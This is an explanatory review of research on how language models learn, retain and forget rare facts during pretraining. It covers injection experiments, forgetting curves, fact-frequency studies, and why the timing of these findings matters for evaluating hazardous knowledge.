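# When language models learn rare and hazardous knowledge during pretraining

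## Pretraining, checkpoints and rare facts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires most of its knowledge of the world during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses a vast collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. Some facts appear in that collection many thousands of times and others in only a handful of documents, and models learn the rare ones late, poorly or not at all. This matters for safety because some of the technical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon is also rare in public text. Developers want to know whether and when a model learns this knowledge during training, and whether they can prevent it.

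After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes pretraining from the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems, writing code and giving helpful answers.

### How prediction stores a fact

The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand items or more. At each position in a text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. Each update of the weights is called a training step and uses many stretches of text at once, called a batch. The learning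 rate sets how large the update is. From time to time the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which researchers can test or resume training from.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training run of a model from the Allen Institute for AI with seven billion parameters, or weights. Each batch held 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The run covered 5.93 trillion tokens in roughly 1.4 million steps. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 2,000 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak. Next came "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the model's mathematics, code and general knowledge, while the learning rate fell to zero. This kind of phase is also called annealing. The model then trained on a final 50 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. The institute published every intermediate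 checkpoint along with the data, and much of the research on how models learn facts depends on such releases.

The training procedure does not treat facts differently from other text. Suppose, though, that a parish history contains the invented sentence "The builder of the church organ in Elmsby was Josiah Crane." A network can predict most of this sentence from grammar and common sense, but when it reaches the name, it can only spread probability over plausible English names. To do better, its weights have to link the Elmsby organ with Crane, and an update that makes "Josiah" more probable at that point strengthens such a link a little.

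*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes the stored link as a key that retrieves a value, as "Paris" might retrieve "Eiffel Tower". In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the feed-forward layers hold these long-term associations, while the attention layers keep track of the text at hand. According to earlier work summarised in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), attention first gathers the tokens of a name into one representation, the feed-forward layers then return what the weights associate with that name, and a late attention layer selects the detail the sentence needs. Zucchet and colleagues reserve the word "knowledge" for information that survives a change of wording, so a model that can only reproduce the parish history's exact sentence has memorised it but does not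 have knowledge in their sense.

A language model is too small to store all of its pretraining text. The Olmo model's pretraining text comes to nearly 24 terabytes at four bytes per token, the figure that *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses. The model's seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Zucchet and colleagues therefore call training a lossy compression of the data, and what it loses depends a good deal on how often each piece of information recurs.

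### Scoring recall

The standard measure of how well a model has learned a fact is the log probability it assigns to the right answer, which is zero if the probability is 1 and negative if it is lower. If the answer "Josiah Crane" splits into three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, each given the text before it, then the whole answer has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018. The natural logarithm of 0.018 is about −4.0, which is also the sum of the three tokens' logarithms (−2.3, −1.6 and −0.1).

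The logarithm is useful because it shows progress that isn't noticeable in the model's answers. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.69 to the log probability, the same as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, even though a model at 0.002 would still almost never write the right name. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used it for this reason in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* to follow invented facts step by step. Pretraining loss, which developers watch during a run, is the negative log probability averaged over all the tokens of a text. It measures how well a model predicts text in general, so a single rare fact hardly changes it.

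Testers put questions to a model in several ways. In a free-answer test, the model writes its reply and a grader marks it. In a multiple-choice test, the model is shown lettered options and picks a letter. A cloze test shows no options. The scoring program places each candidate answer after the question in turn and compares the answers' log probabilities. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a school question about what the Earth's core mainly consists of. The multiple-choice version lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D. The cloze version measures how probable each of those words is as a continuation of the question. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, which penalises long answers. Testers therefore often divide the log probability by the answer's length or compare it with the probability of the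 same words without the question.

The test format can change when a model appears to acquire knowledge. Gu and colleagues tested checkpoints of one seven-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The cloze scores gave a usable signal from early in training, while the multiple-choice scores stayed at the level of guessing until about 400 billion tokens and then overtook them. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice curve might conclude that the model learned the 57 subjects rather suddenly, when it had largely learned to answer by letter. *FineWeb2* (2025) uses cloze scoring for the same reason. But cloze scoring understates what strong models know, so no single format suits a whole training run. On a set of harder science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% by letter and only 69.0% by cloze.

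### Rare facts and failed tests

Long-tail knowledge consists of the many facts that each appear in very few training documents. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition of the term. They use a broad one that includes obscure people and places, specialist expertise, languages with little text online and poorly digitised history. They explain that rare facts are harder to learn because a fact's average contribution to weight updates is proportional to its share of the training text, and harder to retain because later updates from more common material can overwrite them.

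An exposure to a fact is one occasion on which a model trains on text that states it. The number of exposures can differ from the number of web documents that state the fact, because developers filter, deduplicate and repeat documents when preparing training data. The Olmo 3 developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.7 billion after rule-based cleaning, then 9.7 billion after removing duplicates. Within each topic, they then discarded the lowest-quality 40% and repeated the best text up to seven times. A parish history hosted on five mirror sites might therefore appear in such a training run once, seven times or not at all.

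When a checkpoint fails a question about the Elmsby organ, the model may still learn the fact later in training and pass at a later checkpoint. It may also never learn the fact, because the text was missing from the training data, the run ended too soon, or each small gain faded before the next exposure. Or the weights may already store the fact, but the test doesn't elicit it. Testing later checkpoints helps distinguish facts learned late from facts never learned, at least up to the end of the run. Finding a fact that is stored but not elicited requires testing the same checkpoint in a different way.

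That last possibility is common in large models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if, in more than half of its attempts, the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, either alone or followed by a question. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction (the equivalent of asking what Josiah Crane built). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

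Models performed worst on facts from rarely viewed pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages, compared with 99.5% for the most-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages. When reasoning models worked through a question before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they otherwise failed to recall.

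These results probably overstate how well models store truly rare knowledge. Every fact in the test appears in Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in their training data, and page views are only a rough proxy for frequency. Small models do lack many of the facts. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them.

Wrong answers, even over many attempts, are weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never wrote it in 1,000 tries. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token of the answer and lets the model finish. In the organ example, the hard part was producing "Josiah". Such cases are important to safety testers because a user with a better prompt may get an answer that the test did not.

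### Three clocks

Whether a model learns something "late" in pretraining depends on whether we count tokens, exposures or compute. Tokens measure how far a single run has gone. Exposures measure how often the model has been trained on a particular fact. Compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, allows comparison between models of different sizes and is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter per token.

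Suppose a model needs ten exposures to learn a certain kind of fact. If one such fact appears once in every 100 billion tokens, the model will learn it after about a trillion tokens. If another appears ten times, but only in midtraining, the model will learn it many tokens later, even though the two facts are equally hard to learn.

Pythia, a family of open models, shows how compute and token count differ as measures of training progress. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. At any given step, every model has trained on the same tokens and encountered each fact equally often, but the largest has used about 170 times as much compute as the smallest. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that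 abilities on several simple language tasks tend to develop at the same number of tokens whatever the model's size, so the large models have used far more compute by the time these abilities develop.

Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, or about 136 billion tokens, accuracy on certain tasks began to correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data, but mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The smaller models had seen those terms just as often by then, so the number of exposures alone cannot explain the difference.

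### Rare, hazardous and unwritten knowledge

Rare knowledge and hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, overlap only partly. The name of an organ builder is rare but harmless, and so is most knowledge of rare diseases. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare-disease diagnoses even when the prompt included the patient's signs. Some hazardous knowledge is common. It appears in ordinary textbooks, and warnings against mixing household cleaners are on millions of bottles. Findings about rare facts therefore apply only to the scarce part of hazardous knowledge. Even there the evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers experiment on invented or harmless facts, or use tests such as the WMDP benchmark, whose questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but judged safe to publish. Developers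 can also make hazardous text scarce on purpose through data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training data.

Practical skill includes knowing how a procedure goes wrong and what to do about it, which an experienced technician may never have written down. More exposures to the written procedure will not supply this knowledge, though a capable model may infer some of it. Badhe and colleagues count such sparsely documented practice as part of the long tail, but question-and-answer tests measure it badly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes a closer measure. For biological weapons, for example, evaluators could ask novices to carry out a simulation of a core sequence of steps, some with a model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The result depends on the people involved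 as well as on what the model's weights contain.

### Why the date matters

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities while still building them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run. If the model's size and training method stay the same, four times the compute means four times the tokens, so a model that had seen a fact ten times by one test could have seen it forty times by the next.

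Outside evaluators, by contrast, could until recently often test only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing then can catch what a model learns last, but it is too late for risks that arise while the developer is using the model internally.

*How2Everything* (2026) scores models on written instructions for everyday procedures. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.09 at step 9,000, 8.84 at step 743,000 and 10.43 at the end of the main run. After midtraining, a far shorter phase, it scored 22.29. Some of that increase may come from practice with the kind of request used in the test, since midtraining data often includes questions and instructions. Either way, a developer who tested the model at the end of the main run would have seen a score less than half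 as high as the later one.

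## How a model gains and loses a single fact during training

It is hard to follow a real fact through training because you would have to find every document that states or implies it. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars under a prime minister named Zorgon. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 model described above, and inserted the passages into its normal training text.

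### The injection experiment

The experiments started from three checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter (7B) OLMo, saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and three comparable checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter (1B) OLMo. The resumed runs kept the original data order and learning rate schedule. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 4.2 million tokens in total, and an invented passage took up part of one sequence. This setup resembles the way a rare document appears in a real run.

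The 120 passages formed three groups of 40. The model trained on each "duplicated" passage ten times, 100 steps apart, always in the same words. It trained on each "paraphrased" passage at the same ten points, but in a new wording each time. It trained on each "once" passage a single time. After these 1,000 steps, training continued for 1,500 more on ordinary text alone.

Each passage came with 15 probes, for 1,800 in all. A probe is a sentence with its last few words missing, and the score is the log probability the model assigns to the missing words. Five probes per passage tested memorization by repeating a sentence from the passage exactly. Five tested "semantic generalization" by rephrasing those sentences while keeping the same ending. The remaining five tested "compositional generalization", which requires combining information from several sentences. To complete one of these, the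 model has to name the moon of Mars that the government made an agreement with, which requires two separate statements in the passage. The researchers recorded the scores after every training step.

### What one exposure adds

The scores jumped as soon as a batch contained the relevant passage, and began to sink again soon afterwards. A jump takes a few steps to complete because the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, blends each update with the ones before it. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest score within 50 steps of each exposure. They called the size of the jump its effectivity. With ℓ for the log probability of a probe's ending:

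effectivity of exposure *i* = ℓ(peak after exposure *i*) − ℓ(just before exposure *i*)

A rise in log-probability from −6.0 to −5.5 is an effectivity of 0.5, which multiplies the probability by about 1.65. Effectivity was highest for exact wording, lower for rephrased sentences and lowest for compositional probes. The first exposure to a passage added the most, and later ones added roughly equal amounts.

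In the experiment, models did not gain more from each exposure as their general ability improved. The 7B checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than the one trained on 170 billion. The falling learning rate could have hidden an improvement, since it makes later updates smaller, but repeating the test with one constant learning rate for all three checkpoints gave the same result. The 7B model did gain more per exposure than the 1B model, even when both started from the same learning rate.

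Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that long training runs produce knowledgeable models because they supply more exposures to more facts, not because the model gets faster at learning facts along the way. That is plausible for the range they tested, but their earliest checkpoint had already trained on 170 billion tokens. The 1B model's scores fluctuated wildly at that point, which may mean that a model needs some training before it can learn facts stably, and that a small model needs more.

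### How the gain fades

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains *t* steps after the last peak:

retainability(*t*) = [ℓ(*t* steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] ÷ [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

Suppose a probe starts at −6.0, rises to −4.0 after the tenth exposure and falls to −5.2 a thousand steps later. Of the 2.0 gained, 0.8 remains, so the probe's retainability is 0.4. A retainability of zero means that the probe has returned to its starting value.

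When Chang and colleagues plotted average retainability against the logarithm of time, the points fell close to a straight line:

retainability(*t*₂) ≈ retainability(*t*₁) − *a* × log₁₀(*t*₂ ÷ *t*₁)

The slope *a* is the decay constant. If it is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the peak gain with every tenfold increase in steps, such as from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, so forgetting slows over time. The paper calls this a power law, but a straight line on such a plot indicates a logarithmic law. The difference matters for the threshold discussed below.

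The 7B model had these decay constants:

| Passages and probes | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated, exact wording | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Duplicated, rephrased | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Duplicated, compositional | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased, exact wording | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased, rephrased | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased, compositional | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

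Compositional gains were the smallest, but in most conditions they also faded most slowly. Duplicated passages produced larger initial gains than paraphrased ones on all three kinds of probe, but faster forgetting then erased most of that advantage. Chang and colleagues offer this as a reason why removing duplicate documents improves models. However, the effect is not very robust: at the last checkpoint it had disappeared for rephrased probes and reversed for compositional ones, and it also disappeared with smaller batches.

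The decay constants for duplicated passages are lower at the last checkpoint because its learning rate was lower. When the learning rate was held fixed, the model forgot exact wording slightly faster at later checkpoints, and the decay constant for duplicated passages rose from 0.29 to 0.35.

### The learnability threshold

A line that slopes downwards eventually reaches zero. If τ is the time at which it does so, the law becomes

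retainability(*t*) = *a* × log₁₀(τ ÷ *t*)

If the gap between exposures to a fact is longer than τ, the model loses the whole gain from each exposure before the next one. By this reasoning, it will never learn the fact, however long it trains. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap that still allows learning.

The paper's appendix lists the estimated values of τ as "log(Tokens)" without giving the base. The base must be 10, because with natural logs a value of 11 would mean about 60,000 tokens, far less than one batch. For exact wording in the duplicated condition at the middle checkpoint, the value is 11.02, which is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps.

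We consider two facts in a run of two trillion tokens, using this τ and a decay constant of 0.25. We assume the model initially gives each correct answer a probability of 0.001, each exposure adds 0.5 to the log probability, and each gain fades separately along the line.

- The builder of the Elmsby organ appears once every 200 billion tokens. Each exposure lifts the probability to about 0.0016, and it is back at 0.001 well before the next. The tenth exposure leaves the model no better off than the first.
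- The builder of a famous cathedral organ appears once every billion tokens. About a hundred earlier gains are still fading when each new one arrives, and together they are worth about twelve fresh exposures. The log probability rises by about 6, which takes the probability from 0.001 to roughly 0.4.

Recall on this model requires a gap shorter than the threshold, but that may not be enough. A third fact, which appears every 10 billion tokens, is well within the limit, but its overlapping gains add up to only about two fresh exposures, and its probability levels off below 0.003. The example also assumes that the gain from each exposure fades separately. If the accumulated gain faded as a single quantity, losing half its value in every gap of a billion tokens, even the cathedral organ fact's probability would stay below 0.003.

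The threshold of 105 billion tokens is an extrapolation. The researchers followed the scores for about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, or some 6 billion tokens, when the fitted line was still at about 30%, and then extended the line seventeen times further. Over that distance, a small error in the slope has a large effect. If the line starts from the same point, a decay constant of 0.20 instead of 0.25 makes τ ten times larger. Their estimates for the 7B model range from 72 billion to more than a trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint and the probe. If the decay followed a true power law, it would approach zero without ever reaching it, and there would be no sharp threshold. Chang and colleagues caution that the real threshold may differ from the estimates and vary between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the data.

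The estimate depends heavily on batch size. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, τ in the example fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. A factor of 16 comes from measuring τ in tokens, since each step covers a sixteenth as many. Measured in steps, τ fell from about 25,000 to about 10,750. Each exposure added more in the small-batch run, but the researchers concluded that large batches let a model learn more rare facts, because the gains last through longer gaps between exposures. They tried only two batch sizes, and the small-batch run began with a reset optimizer.

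*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) offers a mechanical explanation for much of this. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate η times the weight decay setting λ. Old updates therefore lose influence, and the current weights are roughly an average of the updates from the last 1 ÷ (ηλ) steps. With *B* tokens in a batch, this window is *B* ÷ (ηλ) tokens long. Making the batch one-sixteenth the size shortens the window sixteenfold in tokens, and lowering the learning rate lengthens it, which matches the direction of both results from OLMo.

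To test the idea, Bergsma and colleagues ran finished models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters over their own training batches in the original order. The models predicted the early batches about as well as text they had never trained on. The shape of the curve depended mainly on this averaging time as a share of the whole run, whether the researchers changed it through batch size, learning rate or weight decay. Averaging is only a partial explanation, because the other weights keep changing, so an old update may no longer help even where it survives. Updates from later text can also counteract it.

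### The plateau before individual facts

Zucchet and colleagues studied the part of training that the OLMo experiment left out. They trained a small, 44-million-parameter transformer from random weights, only on synthetic biographies. The standard setting used 64,000 invented people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. Every biography used a fresh combination of sentence templates in random order. For each person, the researchers held back some templates for testing, so a model could not score well by repeating sentences from its training data.

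Learning went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned general statistics, such as which universities exist and that one of them belongs after "received their education in". If there are 200 equally likely universities, a model that has learned only these statistics gives the right one a probability of 1 in 200. In the second phase, performance stayed at this level for a long time, although the model was training on facts about particular people throughout. The model began to connect people with their own attributes only in the third phase.

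The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the number of exposures per person before the plateau ended was roughly constant. Zucchet and colleagues say this supports a statistical explanation, in which the model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the details belong to that person.

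Scores barely moved during the plateau, but attention from the attribute (here, a university) back to the person's name increased steadily. To recall the university, the model must carry information from the tokens of the person's name to the position where the university's name begins. Until attention forms that route, the correction from a wrong prediction spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the stored representation of the person's name.

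An intervention gives stronger evidence that this route is the bottleneck. The researchers saved a reference model at several points during training, then trained a second model from scratch while forcing it to use the reference model's attention patterns. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. With patterns from the first thousand steps, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained model, because at that point most of the attention went to the words that indicate the type of attribute and little went to the name.

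Since every person's facts use the same route, frequent exposure to a few people can build it for everyone. The researchers made exposure uneven by showing the *i*-th person with a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ *i*^α. Everyone appears equally often when α = 0, and a few people dominate when α = 1. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. Higher values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the most frequent people. Uneven exposure also has a drawback in the third phase, when the model learns the rarest people's facts last because those people appear so seldom.

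A two-stage schedule reduced this conflict. The model trained first on a small group of people, which shortened the plateau, and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, it reached 94.9% accuracy. A comparison model trained on 83,000 of them throughout recalled 97.7% of the facts about that group, which is only 63.3% of the facts about all 128,000.

### Comparing the two accounts

In the OLMo experiment every exposure adds something, whereas in the biography experiment exposures have no visible effect on recall for much of the run. This is probably because, by 170 billion tokens, OLMo had already trained on many common facts in naturally uneven data and could carry information from a name to an attribute. If so, when a large model learns a rare fact late in training, the delay is due to the model's exposures to that fact. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that natural text may produce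 further plateaus wherever a task depends on a mechanism the network has not yet developed.

The two studies' results conflict more directly on whether facts become easier to learn over time. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on one group of people after another, it learned later groups more easily, until the declining learning rate slowed it down. They attribute the easier learning to improving attention patterns. The model also forgot more than OLMo did, probably because its training data changed so abruptly.

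Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found the opposite trend with the same invented passages about Mars and other fictional subjects. They continued training OLMo checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, mainly on biomedical abstracts, and showed each checkpoint every passage ten times. Late checkpoints learned less about the passages than early ones and lost more of their performance on six general tests. The pattern held across several batch sizes and learning rates. As pretraining progresses, the feed-forward layers rely on fewer of their memory vectors, and Kim and colleagues suggest that new facts then overwrite old ones more often. After they boosted the least active vectors in a finished model, the model learned more and forgot less, but it still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint.

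These results can be roughly reconciled. Learning gets easier while the recall mechanism forms, and OLMo's had probably formed before its first tested checkpoint. After that, the immediate gain from one exposure stays about the same. Kim and colleagues measured how much remained at the end of a further training run, so their figures include forgetting. Their switch to specialist text at a new learning rate also disturbs a late checkpoint more than its normal schedule would. They acknowledge that they did not test ordinary pretraining, and their result may be a better guide to a final phase of specialist text than to the main run.

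### Forgetting in other training runs

Evidence that trained networks lose rare examples predates these studies. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) describes a speech-recognition model that trained repeatedly on planted phrases until step 50,000 and never afterwards. Ten thousand steps later, the phrases were on average 330 times harder to guess from the model. After another 40,000 steps, they were only slightly easier to guess than phrases it had never trained on. The model forgot the phrases quickly at first and then more slowly, as in OLMo.

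Ordinary measures of progress can miss such losses. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained small GPT-2 models on one general text collection and then on another. The models' predictions of the first collection kept improving overall, but their recall of names that were more frequent in that collection than in the second dropped when the data changed and recovered poorly. Recall also declined markedly when a model trained intensively on selected passages and then continued on other text from the same source. Returning to the passages every 1,000 steps preserved recall better than a hundred passes at once, and with less computation.

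The closest test of the forgetting curve is *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with 7,814 added documents, most of them real papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts. The original run, with otherwise identical data, served as the control. They also compared each inserted document with a similar one they had left out. They measured the likelihood of the document's text, which is closer to measuring memorization than the ability to answer questions.

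For documents that the model trained on once, 68% of the measured initial effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true shares are somewhat lower, because the first checkpoint after an exposure came about 500 updates late on average and missed the peak.

Early and late documents had nearly the same effect on the final checkpoint, so measuring only that checkpoint would have suggested that the model forgot nothing. Early documents, seen when the learning rate was high, initially raised log probability by 0.084 per token, and the model kept 21% of that gain. Documents from near the end of training raised it by only 0.022, but the model kept 82%. In both cases, a gain of about 0.018 remained.

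These figures support the view that forgetting is fast at first and then slows, but they cast some doubt on a sharp threshold. The early documents still had a measurable effect at least 42 billion tokens after their single exposure. The lines that Chang and colleagues fitted to the retention of exact wording in the duplicated condition would be at or near zero by then for the two later 1B checkpoints. The comparison is not decisive, because the learning rate falls to zero in midtraining, which protects what the model still retains.

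Banaei and colleagues also inserted some papers up to 32 times. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.023 for one to 0.726 for 32. This fits the assumption in the organ example that each gain fades separately. If the total had faded as one quantity, each additional exposure should have added less.

How well a model memorizes a text depends on the length of the training run as well as the number of copies. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted texts up to 256 times into the pretraining data of 1B- and 8B-parameter models. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized a text less well than models trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of copies. In further runs with 1B models, memorization of texts inserted only early in training could fade by the end.

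What the model trains on afterwards also affects forgetting, perhaps more than the wording of the fact does. In an experiment from *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one fact and then ten others in sequence. Retention of the first fact was 37.6 percentage points higher when the later facts came as varied examples than when they came as repeated statements. The way the model had learned the first fact made much less difference. This complicates the explanation of deduplication drawn from OLMo, because repetitive text may mainly harm retention of facts other than the one it repeats. Some forgotten facts also kept part of their raised likelihood after the model could no longer answer questions about them.

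Models sometimes recover facts they appeared to have forgotten. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models whose recall of old facts collapsed during finetuning on new ones, then recovered as the same finetuning continued, without further exposure to the old facts. The information must have stayed in the weights. Finetuning on different new facts caused a slow and lasting loss instead.

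## How a fact's frequency affects when it is learned

In the experiments with invented facts, researchers chose how often each fact appeared, but for real facts they have to count the mentions in the training text. The best-known attempt is in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023; first released in November 2022).

### Counting the documents behind an answer

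Kandpal and colleagues took questions from two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They defined a question's "relevant documents" as the training documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention Dante and Florence. To find them, the researchers used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a document to entries in a database of people, places and things. The linker took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

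A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one randomly chosen relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information. Of 100 documents counted as relevant to a fact, therefore, only about 33 may state it.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. The questions with few relevant documents were not inherently harder, since people given the relevant Wikipedia text scored highest on those with the fewest. Smaller open models showed the same trend when their prompt contained the right paragraph.

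To test whether the documents caused the knowledge, the researchers trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They chose 100 questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either. The experiment is good evidence that models learn common facts from these documents, but it shows little about the effect of a handful of documents.

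### The forecast for larger models

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to learn rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model tested. The paper's introduction, however, mentions 10¹⁵. The researchers also doubted that more data would help much, because largely the same facts were common and rare in the five text collections they compared.

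This forecast now looks wrong. No developer has built a model close to that size, yet Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store nearly all the Wikipedia facts in their test. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent. Rarer facts are still harder to recall, but reasoning before answering cut Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap between the most-viewed and least-viewed pages from 21.4 percentage points to 12.5.

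Later work also replaced the straight line with a curve. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers automatically against bibliographic databases. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. The quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, fitted the formula

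quality = σ(α × log₁₀ *P* + β × log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The other letters are fitted constants. Across 16 models of known size, the formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. On average, ten times as many works on a topic raised the quality score by about 0.08. Frequency matters most in the middle of the curve, because a very small model invents references even on popular topics and a sufficiently large one would do well even on obscure ones.

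### Following recall through a training run

All of these studies tested finished models, so they show which facts a model knows but not when it learned them. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts through the training of a version of OLMo 7B. They asked about each fact in 12 languages, every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000 and then every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the full expected name. To estimate a fact's frequency, they counted the training documents that contained both its subject and its object, such as France and Paris.

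In English, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly by step 50,000, an eighth of the way through training, and barely improved afterwards. Across all languages, the correlation between a fact's frequency and the probability of recall was weak after 20 billion and 41 billion tokens. It had reached 0.95 by 125 billion tokens, still early in training, and was 0.93 at the last checkpoint.

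The study counts how many documents in the whole collection contain each fact. By 125 billion tokens, the model had trained on only about a sixteenth of the collection, so it had trained on roughly 60 of the documents containing a fact that appears in 1,000. The early plateau in English probably reflects the choice of facts. Most of them are common in English text, so they are a poor guide to how long a model keeps learning rarer ones.

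Frequency can correlate highly with recall across groups of facts and still predict poorly whether a model recalls a particular fact. Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model could recall at step 400,000 from those it couldn't. The best cut-off for English was 108 documents, which sorted 82% of the facts correctly. Labelling every English fact "recalled" would have been correct for about 80% of them. The model failed to recall roughly 200 facts that were above the cut-off.

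In the other languages, the model often recalled facts below the cut-off, from 134 in French to 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, where the same facts are more common. In support, they found that the model's internal representations were closer to their English counterparts for the rare facts it recalled than for those it didn't. Many of the recalled facts involved names, or relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, so some may have been correct guesses. But if the transfer explanation is right, counting a fact in only one language can seriously understate a model's exposure to it.

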